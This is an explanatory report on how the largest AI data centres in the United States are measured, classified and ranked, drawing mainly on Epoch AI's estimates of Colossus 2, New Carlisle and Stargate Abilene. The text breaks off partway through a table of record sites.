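# The largest AI computing sites in the United States and the European Union, 2021 to 2030

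## What a frontier AI cluster is and how its size is measured

The most capable AI models, called frontier models, run on specialised chips, which companies now install by the hundred thousand in data centres the size of large warehouses. Most of the biggest sites are in the United States. Their owners rarely publish full details, so outside researchers compile the public record from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and models, publishes one such list, which covered 99 sites in late November 2026. The largest had more than a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of electrical capacity for computing. By comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

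Ranking these places is harder than it sounds. "Largest" can refer to chips, computing speed, electricity or money, and the answers don't always agree.

### Why the chips sit together

To train a model, a developer repeatedly feeds it data, checks its predictions and adjusts its internal numbers, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. One Nvidia H100, the field's standard chip for comparison, can do at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 8-bit number format common in training. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) assumes that chips average 40 percent of their peak during training. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a round figure chosen for illustration, would take one H100 about 4,000 years, or 100,000 of them about two weeks if the work divided perfectly.

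Each chip in a frontier AI cluster handles part of the data or part of the model, and the chips must constantly exchange results before they can continue. Slow links between them leave very expensive hardware idle, which is the main reason for putting the chips close together and connecting them with fast networks.

Inference, or answering users' requests with a finished model, is less demanding than training. A single request needs only a small group of chips, so a company can serve its users from many separate locations. In practice, the big sites do both training and inference.

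### Buildings, campuses, sites and clusters

An AI chip may be a graphics processor (GPU) from Nvidia or a custom design such as Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium. It sits in a server alongside ordinary processors, memory and network equipment. Servers fill a building, and several buildings on one piece of land make a campus. Amazon runs a campus of 18 buildings in New Carlisle, Indiana, for the AI company Anthropic. DataCenterNews reports that the campus covers 1,200 acres and that each building exceeds 200,000 square feet.

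A site is one or more nearby buildings that house AI chips and have a common owner or operator. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI counts buildings as nearby if they are less than 10 kilometres apart, and it does not require a network between them. An AI cluster is a set of AI chips networked so that they can work on one training run. A site may hold one cluster, several, or part of one.

Others draw the boundary of a site differently. Data Center Map's *About our Data* points out that one operator may market a four-building campus as a single data centre while another markets each building separately. Pilz and colleagues, who catalogued about 500 "AI supercomputers", considered four boundaries: the building, the campus, a fixed distance of a few miles, and any set of chips able to train a large model, wherever the chips are. The last definition would best suit the study of AI, but outsiders could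 not apply it because public reports almost never describe the networks connecting the chips. A building was too small a unit, since well-connected chips often span several. The researchers could not use distance because they lacked precise locations for most of their systems, so they chose the campus.

The largest site is not necessarily the largest training cluster. For example, the chips at Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, belong to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which older sources call xAI, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists three users: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-software firm Cursor. The hardware also arrived in blocks. SpaceX's stock-market filing describes a first cluster of about 110,000 processors, a second of 110,000 and an expansion of at least 220,000 more. The site's total is therefore an upper limit on what any one of the three companies can train with there.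 Even a sole user seldom needs a whole system at once. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company-owned systems had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required, not counting the experiments that come before a run.

A cluster can also span several campuses. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both trained large models this way, according to the same study, though Epoch AI judged in June 2026 that linking campuses was still uncommon and that developers had shown it only below frontier scale. *Data Centers 2026*, by datacenterrichness, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis already ranks multi-campus systems as well as single campuses.

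Press accounts blur the difference. Data Centre Magazine's *AWS* describes Project Rainier, the Amazon system that serves Anthropic, as one cluster of nearly 500,000 chips spread across data centres in the United States. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) quotes the head of Amazon's cloud business as saying in October 2025 that about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana, and assigns them to the first seven buildings at New Carlisle. These are very probably the same chips, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

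### The four measures

The number of chips is the simplest measure of a cluster's size but the least informative. In January 2019 the leading AI supercomputer, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had 27,648 AI chips. Colossus, the leader in March 2025, had about seven times as many chips (200,000) but more than fifty times the computing performance. Chip counts can also be ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 package contains two B200 GPUs, so "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 GPUs or 100,000. Epoch AI's *Methodology* reports that, in Epoch's experience, industry sources usually mean 50,000 GPUs.

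H100-equivalents, or H100e, correct for differences between chips. They express a site's computing capacity as the number of H100s with the same peak speed:

H100e = total peak 8-bit FLOP/s ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

FLOP/s stands for floating-point operations per second, and a cluster's total is the sum of its chips' peak speeds. Nvidia's data sheet lists 3.958 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the H100. That speed requires sparsity, a technique that speeds up the arithmetic by skipping zeros. Epoch AI uses half that figure because, as far as it knows, most frontier training runs don't use sparsity. Chips also compute faster with less precise numbers, and Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit ones. Pilz and colleagues measured their growth trend in 16-bit operations because it was unclear when 8-bit training had become widespread, so their speeds aren't directly comparable with 8-bit figures.

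IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, in megawatts:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Server power per chip includes the chip's share of the processors, memory and networking in its server. The factor of 1.14 covers the rest of the computing equipment. Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2's server power at about 830 megawatts in June 2026; multiplying by 1.14 gives 946 megawatts of IT power.

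Cooling, lighting and electrical losses come on top, and they make up the difference between IT power and facility power:

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to the power used by its computing hardware, or IT power. A value of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 at hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies such as Amazon and Google, and 1.4 elsewhere, unless it has better evidence for a particular site. Peak values exceed yearly averages because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Google's data centres averaged 1.09 in 2025. For an early stage of OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI estimated 206 megawatts of IT power and 288 megawatts of facility power, a ratio of about 1.4.

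News reports often give a power figure without saying which kind it is. DataCenterNews reports that the New Carlisle site will eventually draw 2.2 gigawatts, while Epoch AI projects 1.9 gigawatts of IT power for the finished site. The two figures could easily describe the same plan.

Epoch AI estimates a site's cost by multiplying its IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt. Servers and networks account for $26 billion of that, and land, buildings and utility works for the other $12 billion. The equivalent rate per gigawatt of facility power is typically about $30 billion. Epoch AI applies the $38 billion rate to every site, whatever its chips or opening date, on the grounds that the price of AI chips per watt has barely changed. Because the estimate is calculated from IT power alone, it is not independent evidence of a site's size. The actual cost depends on factors such as negotiated chip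 prices, local wages and tax breaks.

For most sites the arithmetic runs backwards. The owner has not disclosed a chip count, so Epoch AI starts from IT power, often inferred from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. It then works out the likely chip type from what the owner was acquiring a quarter earlier and divides:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × 1.14)

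Server overhead is the ratio of a whole server's power to that of its AI chips alone. An H100e figure calculated from a power estimate includes any error in that estimate, and may also be off because of a wrong guess about the chips. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

### Two sites, two rankings

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second in early November 2026, though Colossus 2 had much more computing capacity. The figures below are for operational capacity, meaning chips that are installed and ready for use. The chip counts, facility power and watts per H100e come from simple arithmetic on Epoch AI's estimates.

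| | New Carlisle | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Amazon | SpaceXAI |
| AI chips | more than 1 million | about 440,000 |
| IT power | 1,037 MW | 946 MW |
| Facility power at default PUE | about 1,240 MW | about 1,320 MW |
| Capital cost | $39.3 billion | $35.8 billion |
| Computing capacity | 818,000 H100e | 1,112,000 H100e |
| IT power per H100e | about 1,270 W | about 850 W |

The two sites rank in opposite order by power and by computing capacity because they need different amounts of power per H100e, as the last row shows. Amazon's New Carlisle site had 1,037 million watts for 818,000 H100e, or about 1,270 watts each, while Colossus 2 had 946 million watts for 1,112,000 H100e, or about 850 watts each. New Carlisle had 10 percent more power but needed roughly 49 percent more per unit of computing, so its computing capacity was about three-quarters that of Colossus 2.

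The difference comes from the chips. The first seven buildings at New Carlisle used nearly 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to supply about 300,000 H100e. Each chip supplied about 0.6 H100e and used roughly 800 watts of IT power. Colossus 2 uses Nvidia's B200 and B300, which supply about 2.5 H100e each on roughly 2,150 watts. An Nvidia chip therefore does about four times the arithmetic of a Trainium2 on less than three times the power. New Carlisle's average power per H100e is already falling. The two buildings that Epoch AI added to the operating total in October 2026 work out at about 960 watts per H100e, the same ratio Epoch AI projects for later buildings with the newer Trainium3.

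Switching from IT power to facility power may also reverse the order. Amazon gets a default PUE of 1.2 because it counts as a hyperscaler, while SpaceXAI's default is 1.4, which would put Colossus 2 ahead. Neither value was measured at the site it is applied to.

A 10 percent lead in IT power is small compared with an error factor of 1.4, so it remained uncertain which site had more. Colossus 2's 36 percent lead in computing is more certain, partly because SpaceX's filing gives chip numbers and power directly. By the end of November, Epoch AI had raised its figures for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts and 1,475,000 H100e, which put it first on both measures. The same reversal then appeared between the next two sites, New Carlisle and Abilene. New Carlisle had more power, at 1,037 megawatts against 824, but Abilene had more computing, at 1,019,000 H100e against 818,000.

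H100e is the better measure for judging what kind of model a company could train. IT power is closer to what outsiders can check and is more useful for planning an electricity grid.

### What peak capacity leaves out

H100 equivalents (H100e) and power capacity both measure a site's maximum. If chips average 40 percent of their peak during training, the 1,112,000 H100e at Colossus 2 would do the work of about 445,000 H100s running at peak. Epoch AI estimates that average electricity consumption is 60 to 80 percent of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance.

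Peak speed is also a poor guide to inference performance, which is often limited by how fast a chip can read its memory. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for sale in China, has about one-seventh of the H100's raw computing power, but Pilz and colleagues note that it performs about as well on some inference tasks because of its high memory bandwidth. Measuring a site full of H20s in H100e would therefore greatly understate its capacity to serve users.

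A weak network slows a training run without changing the site's H100e, although the owner can usually fix this for 10 to 20 percent of the system's cost. Software also affects training. AMD's MI300X has a higher theoretical speed than the H100, but SemiAnalysis found it less useful for large-scale training. The comparison above therefore calls for caution, since Trainium and Nvidia capacity with the same H100e may not train a model equally fast.

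The totals also don't show how much computing power each user gets. Epoch AI listed 96 sites in November 2026 and could name a user for 71 of them, some speculatively. The contracts between users and site owners are often secret. Outsiders can estimate reasonably well how many chips Colossus 2 holds, but not how many of them Anthropic rents or how many are training a new model on a given day.

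## How listings tell operational, under-construction and announced sites apart

The developer Crusoe (2026) announced in March 2026 that it would build a campus for Microsoft in Abilene, Texas, beside the one it was finishing for OpenAI. It projected a combined capacity of about 2.1 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, only about 0.3 gigawatts was running in Abilene nearly a month later. The figures are consistent because the first includes planned capacity and the second covers only what was operating. A ranking that compares one site's planned capacity with another's operating capacity will be badly wrong.

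### The three statuses

Operational capacity has chips that are installed and usable now. Capacity is under construction from the start of building work until its chips are usable. Announced capacity has been publicly promised or planned, but nobody has yet seen building work on it.

These labels describe capacity, so a single site may carry all three. In late July 2026, OpenAI's Abilene campus had four running buildings and four more that had roofs but no confirmed chips. It was fair to call the site operational, but a listing would have doubled the true operational figure if it used the site's end-state capacity, meaning the capacity it would have once all its planned buildings are finished.

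Some trackers divide the early stages more finely. Global Energy Monitor, which tracks power plants, reserves "announced" for projects that have taken no concrete step such as applying for a permit. A project moves to "pre-construction" when its developer is seeking approvals, land rights or financing, and a proposal becomes "shelved" after two years without activity. Scollard's *Data center dataset schema and definitions* describes the scale used by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which begins at "disclosed". Wood Mackenzie also gives each new construction or expansion announcement its own row, so a single facility can appear several times.

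Listings also need a threshold for calling a site operational. In its older dataset of GPU clusters, Epoch AI treats a cluster as existing when more than 80 percent of its chips are available for training. When Epoch AI compared construction speeds, it found that some companies date a site from the day it first draws power and others from the day its first computing cluster comes online.

### What evidence moves a site along

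| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Press release | Announced | Whether and when work will begin |
| Permit application | Announced | Whether the plan will change |
| Land clearing | Under construction | How many buildings will follow |
| Finished roof | Under construction | Cooling, power and chips |
| Cooling equipment in place | Under construction | Whether the chips have arrived |
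| Working power connection | Under construction, close to operation | Whether the chips have arrived |
| Live computing load, or the chip owner's confirmation | Operational | How much of the building is in use |

Projects don't always follow this order. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy and data-centre projects, dates the first finished shell at Abilene to December 2024. Crusoe applied for an air permit for the site's gas turbines a month later. At the neighbouring Microsoft campus, land clearing began almost five months before Crusoe announced the customer.

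The start of construction is easier to date than any other step. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show cleared land and new buildings, and they arrive about every three days, though clouds can hide the ground. Sharper commercial images cost money and come less regularly, but they show the equipment around a building.

The last step is the hardest to observe because the chips are indoors. Without direct evidence, Epoch AI assumes a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows time to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If cooling or power equipment is still missing at that point, Epoch AI postpones the date until there is evidence of both. Drone footage, thermal images and the number of cars parked outside can help.

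Saxena reports in *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* (2026) that Crusoe built a 300-megawatt gas plant at Abilene to supplement limited utility power while it waited for more grid capacity. (Cleanview puts the plant at 360 megawatts.) A building with an incomplete grid connection may therefore already be running, and a finished substation isn't proof of operation either.

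Company timetables are weak evidence by themselves. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, compared announcements with images of two sites, Khazna's data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and Colossus in Memphis. It found inconsistencies between the companies' statements and visible activity. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's listing, so the study is not a fully independent endorsement of the satellite method.

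### A dataset built from public reports

Pilz and colleagues built their catalogue of AI supercomputers mainly from what owners chose to publish. They ran automated web searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", covering January 2019 to early 2025 in consecutive 12-day windows, and found more than 20,000 websites. A language model extracted system names and chip counts from these, which left about 2,500 possible systems for people to check. They also added entries from existing lists, including the Top500 supercomputer ranking.

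To qualify, a system needed at least 1 percent of the performance of the largest known system when it opened. For systems after 2024, Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) sets a fixed minimum of 1,000 H100e. An upgrade that raises performance by more than 20 percent, or replaces most of the chips, creates a new entry. Anyone adding up the entries must first remove the superseded ones.

The dataset's main operating categories are "existing" and "planned", with no separate status for construction. A planned cluster can qualify if Epoch AI expects it to meet the size threshold once it opens, whether or not construction has started. "Planned" therefore includes both capacity under construction and capacity that is only announced. The confirmed operating systems held about 830,000 H100 and H200 chips, and the planned ones would have added 920,000 H100s. Pilz and colleagues left all 113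 planned entries out of their analysis.

The dataset's opening dates tend to be later than the real ones. The researchers usually used the date of the first report that a system existed, which they expect to be a few weeks to a few months after it came online. Dates can also be too early, because some owners announce systems before customers can use them.

Pilz and colleagues estimated that their data covered 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity as of March 2025. They checked this against estimates of chip production, company holdings, Chinese capacity and the systems behind the largest training runs. The data covered 43 percent of Meta's chips, 20 percent of Microsoft's and none of Apple's. By chip type, they covered 20 to 37 percent of H100s but less than 4 percent of Google's TPUs. Nvidia sells to many customers and gains from publicity about their systems, while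 Google mostly keeps its TPUs in its own data centres and has less reason to publicise them.

Epoch AI has since deprecated the dataset and directs readers to its newer listing of data centres. The old dataset is still useful for sites that opened before 2024, which the new one mostly leaves out.

### A listing built from satellite images

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced the newer listing in November 2025. It had 13 sites, all in the United States, which held about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, or roughly 15 percent of the world's stock. A year later the listing covered 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6 gigawatts of facility power. On 3 December Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46 percent of global AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent.

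That interval is wide enough that the world could have anywhere from about 1.3 times the listed capacity (at 79 percent coverage) to about 3.3 times (at 30 percent). Coverage also roughly tripled in a year, so the listing's total grew partly because Epoch AI added sites it had not yet researched, and that growth doesn't measure the pace of construction worldwide.

Epoch AI adds a future site only if construction has begun and it judges that the site has a significant chance of completion, so its listing mostly looks only two or three years ahead. Other trackers cover projects where construction has not begun. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* explains how the company searches state permits and developers' websites for them. In one Texas permit database, it found 312 pages about OpenAI's Abilene project, filed under the name Longhorn Data Center.

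The entry rule applies to whole sites, so a site can be listed as under construction when work has begun on only some of its buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* lists a planned ten-building campus in Texas as under construction, with no current capacity and 1,400 megawatts of projected IT power. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) described roofing work on the first building. A stricter classification would count only the buildings where work had begun as under construction and the rest as announced. Projected totals don't separate the two, so they are best read as the capacity of the completed site.

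Epoch AI's *Records* describes labels that rate the identification of each site's owner and user as "confident", "likely" or "speculative". Another field shows whether the chip type came from a company disclosure or Epoch AI's own estimate. Dated entries, averaging about six per site, record how many buildings were operating and with how much power.

### From cooling fans to computing capacity

Before estimating a building's size, Epoch AI has to establish that it is a data centre and not a warehouse. It can usually tell from the combination of cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Permits can then provide the number of generators, the floor plans and the owner's name.

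Epoch AI starts its power estimate with the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. It identifies the type of equipment, counts the units and measures features such as the number and diameter of the fans. It then estimates cooling capacity from these details, using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, from which the model calculates 210.5 megawatts of cooling capacity. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. Some of the heat comes from lighting and power supplies, so IT power must be lower than cooling capacity. Epoch AI assumes a peak overhead of 20 percent for Google, which would put IT power between about 175 and 210 megawatts.

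Epoch AI then determines the chip type, usually by inferring it from the owner's recent acquisitions. For example, it assumes Nvidia B200s for a Microsoft site opening in the second quarter of 2025 and a mix of two TPU generations for a Google site opening in early 2026. It then uses the chip type to convert IT power into a chip count and H100e.

This could become circular, because some of Epoch AI's estimates of who owns which chips, such as its estimate of SpaceXAI's holdings, come from its analysis of data centres. Epoch AI says it uses only the independent parts of the ownership data for this step.

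The cooling model could in theory be off by a factor of two, since the same equipment can run at different operating points, but Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice. Its estimates were almost exact in the two cases where it obtained a true cooling capacity. In other cases, they fell between 77 and 118 percent of a reference value, such as an estimate from chip numbers. These checks are weaker evidence than they appear, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the reference data. It gives a more cautious error margin of a factor of 1.4 for 80 percent of its estimates, which means a range of roughly 71 to 140 megawatts for an estimate of 100.

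Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once treated the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious cooling fans outside.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images have limited value for tracking computing power, since chip numbers, chip types and power use are hard to extract from them. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that satellites cannot see chips through a roof, but argues that images can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. The objection applies more to estimates of H100e than to estimates of power. In April 2026, Epoch AI projected 4.2 million H100e for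 Shackelford, and in July it lowered the projection to 3.6 million. Both projections assumed 1,400 megawatts of IT power, and only the assumptions about future chips had changed.

### Stargate Abilene

Abilene is the flagship of Stargate, the data-centre programme of OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Crusoe built the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Abilene is one of the best tests of the method because the companies have disclosed so much about it.

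Epoch AI had six sources for the facility power of each building, including company reports and its own cooling and chip models. Their estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI chose 147 as the most trustworthy and consistent figure. The highest estimate is 1.37 times the lowest, a difference of about 400 megawatts across eight buildings, which is as much as a large site.

IT power is better established. Crusoe had reported 103 megawatts per building, along with about 50,000 Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* traces the build-out as follows:

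| Date | Stage | Operational IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | Land clearing begins for Buildings 1 and 2 | 0 MW | 0 |
| 28 June 2025 | Building 1 nearly finished, chillers in place | 0 MW | 0 |
| 26 September 2025 | Building 1 operating | 103 MW | 127,000 |
| 24 December 2025 | Building 2 operating | 206 MW | 255,000 |
| 23 May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 operating (estimate) | 412 MW | 509,000 |
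| 10 September 2026 | Buildings 5 and 6 operating, after a statement by Oracle | 618 MW | 764,000 |
| 1 November 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 operating (estimate) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |

The first building took almost 16 months from land clearing to full operation, and the second almost 19. Crusoe says it built and "energized" both in under a year. Energising a building means supplying it with power, which can happen well before its chips are ready.

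A similar difference appeared in September 2025, when Crusoe announced that the first phase, Buildings 1 and 2, was live. Cleanview records 200 megawatts as operational from that month. But in a satellite image from 26 September, only Building 1 looked complete, with cars parked beside it. Trucks and construction equipment still surrounded Building 2. Epoch AI counted one building as operational and used a state filing and later images to date the second to late December.

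On 17 April 2026 Epoch AI reported that four buildings were operating at Abilene, with about 0.6 gigawatts of facility power. Five days later Oracle posted that 200 megawatts was operational there, which implied only two buildings, and Epoch AI corrected its timeline the same day. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked complete from outside in March, though fewer cars were parked next to them than next to the first two. The mistake had doubled the operating total, a larger error than the factor of 1.4 attached to the power estimates. That factor covers uncertainty about how much power a building can use, not about whether it has opened.

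Firmer evidence came on 10 September, when an Oracle executive said on an earnings call that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts, to the customer. Epoch AI took "delivered" to mean that the chips were ready, because Oracle owns the chips and does not run the buildings. At Shackelford, by contrast, the developer's delivery date is when it hands a finished building to its tenant, which comes before full operation.

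The opening date for the last 206 megawatts at Abilene is inferred. In March 2026, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had the previous September. Epoch AI reasoned that Building 3 had taken about seven more months to open, so Building 8 would open around 1 November. But it had since moved Building 3's opening from April to 23 May, which by the same reasoning would move Building 8's to about 18 November. The difference is small, but 1 November is an estimate, not an observed opening date. Oracle had given no date for the two buildings, so the best-supported figure for the campus was 618 megawatts and the best estimate was 824.

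The forecasts had also slipped. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Abilene to pass 1 gigawatt of facility power in July 2026. That takes seven buildings at 147 megawatts each, and the later timeline doesn't show seven until November 2026.

The Microsoft campus is a separate project on adjacent land. OpenAI and Oracle had planned to expand there but withdrew, and Nvidia and Meta reportedly showed interest before Microsoft took it over. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* lists the campus as under construction, with no operating capacity, and dates the start of land clearing to 2 November 2025. A regulatory filing gives completion dates of September and November 2027 for two buildings, each with 336 megawatts of IT power. Crusoe expects to energise the first in mid-2027. Crusoe's figure of 900 megawatts for the campus matches the size of the planned on-site power plant, while the two buildings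 would have 672 megawatts of IT power in total.

Epoch AI projects that the computing capacity there will reach 1,481,000 H100 equivalents, about 45 percent more than on OpenAI's campus, while using less power. It assumes that Microsoft will install Nvidia's newer Rubin chips.

In March 2026, about 0.3 of Crusoe's 2.1 gigawatts was operating and the remaining 1.8 was under construction, half of it at the land-clearing stage. By late November, operating capacity had probably risen to 1.2 gigawatts, leaving Microsoft's 0.9 under construction.

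### Cases that strain the definitions

A finished shell without chips is still under construction. Buildings 5 to 8 at Abilene were at this stage in July 2026, when they had roofs and a substation that appeared finished. A rule based on outside evidence can class such a building as operational too early. If cooling and power are in place but the chips arrive late, using the 150-day assumption means counting capacity that nobody can use yet.

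Cleared land is weaker evidence than a building shell. In April 2026, Epoch AI found some cleared land at Lordstown, Ohio, another Stargate location, but no visible construction of a large data centre. It still included Lordstown among six sites "under active construction". Land clearing meets Epoch AI's usual test for the start of construction, but Lordstown is mainly a factory for servers and data-centre equipment, so the cleared land was little guide to how much computing would follow.

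A site with detailed paperwork but no building work is still at the announced stage. *Massive 1.5 million sq ft data center campus planned for West Texas*, from TechRadar, describes Crusoe's filings for two buildings at Jayton, Texas. The filings give floor areas, a combined investment of $4.8 billion and opening dates in May and July 2029, but construction is not due to start until January 2027 and no customer is named. On Global Energy Monitor's finer scale, Jayton might count as pre-construction because of the permit work.

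A paused site is harder to classify, because "under construction" implies that work is continuing. ServerNews' *Crusoe набрала контрактов почти на 5 ГВт ИИ ЦОД* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in June 2026 that Crusoe had halted work on a 1.8-gigawatt campus in Cheyenne, Wyoming, at the request of an unnamed client. A phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was also paused. Both sites still meet the definition because building had begun, but a useful listing would mark the pause and remove the opening date. Reclassifying the capacity as "announced" would hide the money already spent.

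A site's capacity is operational if the chips work and the owner can use them or rent them out, even when the tenant isn't publicly known. Without knowing the tenant, however, it is unclear which company's total should include the capacity. Meta was only a reported prospective tenant at Crusoe's campus in Childress, Texas, so adding that capacity to Meta's total would have been premature.

A building may also be running without being an AI site. Epoch AI had included five production data centres and a tent-like building in its figures for Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio. Satellite images had shown the buildings but not what was inside them. In April 2026 an industry expert told Epoch AI that the tent was not for AI and that 129,000 H100s assigned to the data centres were elsewhere. Epoch AI removed the buildings, and Prometheus's projected final capacity fell from 1.2 million to 1.0 million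 H100e.

The two campuses at Abilene could be listed as one site or two, since nearby buildings can count as one site if they share either an owner or an operator. Oracle owns the chips on one campus and Microsoft owns those on the other, which favours two entries, but Crusoe developed both, which could justify one. Epoch AI lists two. A single entry would have an end-state IT power of 1,496 megawatts and might well rank differently.

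### Which way the listings lean

The older clusters dataset over-represents owners who publicise their systems. It probably undercounts clusters owned by Google and Amazon, which have little reason to describe every cluster built with their own chips. Its coverage of large Chinese companies is especially poor, although Pilz and colleagues estimate that it includes 10 to 20 percent of total Chinese performance, about the same share as elsewhere. To protect sources, the public version conceals the names of Chinese systems and rounds their figures to one significant digit, so it is unsuitable for following a particular Chinese site.

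The satellite-based listing is biased towards large American sites. A campus covering hundreds of acres attracts news coverage and is easy to find in satellite images, while many sites below 100 megawatts go unnoticed. These smaller sites could together hold a significant amount of computing, and leaving them out makes AI capacity look more concentrated in large campuses than it is.

Epoch AI accepts smaller sites outside the United States to make its listing more geographically balanced. A count of its sites therefore gives a higher foreign share than a list with one size threshold for every country would. The listing doesn't necessarily overstate foreign capacity, because large sites abroad can be harder to find and measure. Many governments publish fewer permits than American local authorities do, and substations are often inside buildings in China and sometimes in the Gulf states. A European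 site may be missing from the list because it is too small or because there is less public evidence of it.

Trackers of planned projects have the opposite problem. Cleanview notes that some developers advertise a 1-gigawatt site in the hope of attracting a tenant. A tracker that lists every such proposal gives early warning of what might be built, but it also counts projects that may never find a customer, a power supply or the money to begin.

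## The largest operating sites in the United States, 2021 to 2026

At the start of 2021, the largest publicly known AI system in the United States had the computing capacity of roughly 2,000 H100s. By the end of November 2026, the largest operating site had the capacity of nearly 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI's estimate. The data up to mid-2024 come mainly from Pilz and colleagues' catalogue, and the rest from Epoch AI's newer listing.

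### From laboratory machines to company clusters

Summit, the leading supercomputer in January 2019, was at Oak Ridge. It ran on Nvidia's V100 chips, needed 13 megawatts and cost about $200 million in 2025 prices. Pilz and colleagues found several large systems from 2017 and 2018 that may have remained the biggest until 2021, but their data could be missing larger ones.

Summit's peak of about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations a second corresponds to 1,750 H100e. (A footnote in the paper gives a peak ten times higher, which is probably a misprint, since in the text Colossus is just over 50 times as fast as Summit.) Pilz and colleagues convert older chips using the least precise number format each supports, down to 8-bit. The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but Summit's V100 chips have no such gain. Colossus in early 2025 therefore had about 57 times Summit's 16-bit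 speed but about 114 times its H100e.

V100s made up more than 90 percent of the installed performance in the catalogue between 2019 and 2021. Their successor, the A100, was the most common chip by 2023, and the H100 made up more than half of the total by July 2024. One A100 equals about 0.32 H100e. The table converts some well-known American systems from those years to H100e, though it isn't a complete list of record holders.

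| Period | System | Owner | AI chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to about 2021 | Summit | US Department of Energy | 27,648 V100s | 1,750 |
| 2022 | Research cluster | Meta | about 6,000 A100s | 1,900 |
| 2022 | Cluster used for GPT-4 | Microsoft | about 25,000 A100s (unconfirmed) | 7,900 |
| 2023 | Research cluster | Meta | about 16,000 A100s | 5,000 |
| Late 2023 | Two separate clusters | Meta | 24,000 H100s each | 24,000 each |

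The Microsoft row has the weakest evidence because neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has published a chip count for the GPT-4 cluster. The 25,000 figure is the one outside analysts usually repeat. Meta's numbers come from Measured AI's newsletter article *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, which relies on Meta's own account. The article doesn't give the chip type for the earlier clusters, so the table assumes A100s, the usual choice at the time. In 2022, Meta's training jobs each used only 128 to 512 of the 6,000 chips in a cluster. A year later, single jobs ran on 16,000 chips.

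Meta built its two H100 clusters with different networks. One used InfiniBand, a specialised technology for supercomputers, and the other used RoCE, which runs over Ethernet. Each cluster had about 14 times as many H100e as Summit.

Most of that increase came from better chips. The web page *Power & grid demand*, which reproduces part of Epoch AI's older dataset, lists clusters of 10,000 H100s at Tesla and at the AI company Imbue, with 15 megawatts per cluster. Each cluster had nearly six times Summit's H100e but needed hardly more power.

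Government laboratories kept building large machines but no longer had the largest ones. In March 2025 the largest public system known to Pilz and colleagues was El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It had 22 percent of the performance of Colossus, or about 44,000 H100e.

### The record sites since August 2024

In June 2026, Epoch AI published a list of record sites that starts in August 2024. It has since revised several of its estimates, so the table gives both the June figure and the latest one for each date.

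| Date | Site | Chip owner | User at the time | H100e, June 2026 series | H100e, later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August 2024 | Google Papillion, Nebraska | Google | Google DeepMind (speculative) | 80,000 | 101,000 (date of increase unclear) |
| 2 September 2024 | Colossus 1, Tennessee | xAI (now SpaceXAI) | xAI | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 17 February 2025 | Colossus 1 | xAI | xAI | 200,000 | 200,000 |
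| 23 June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 300,000 | 300,000 |
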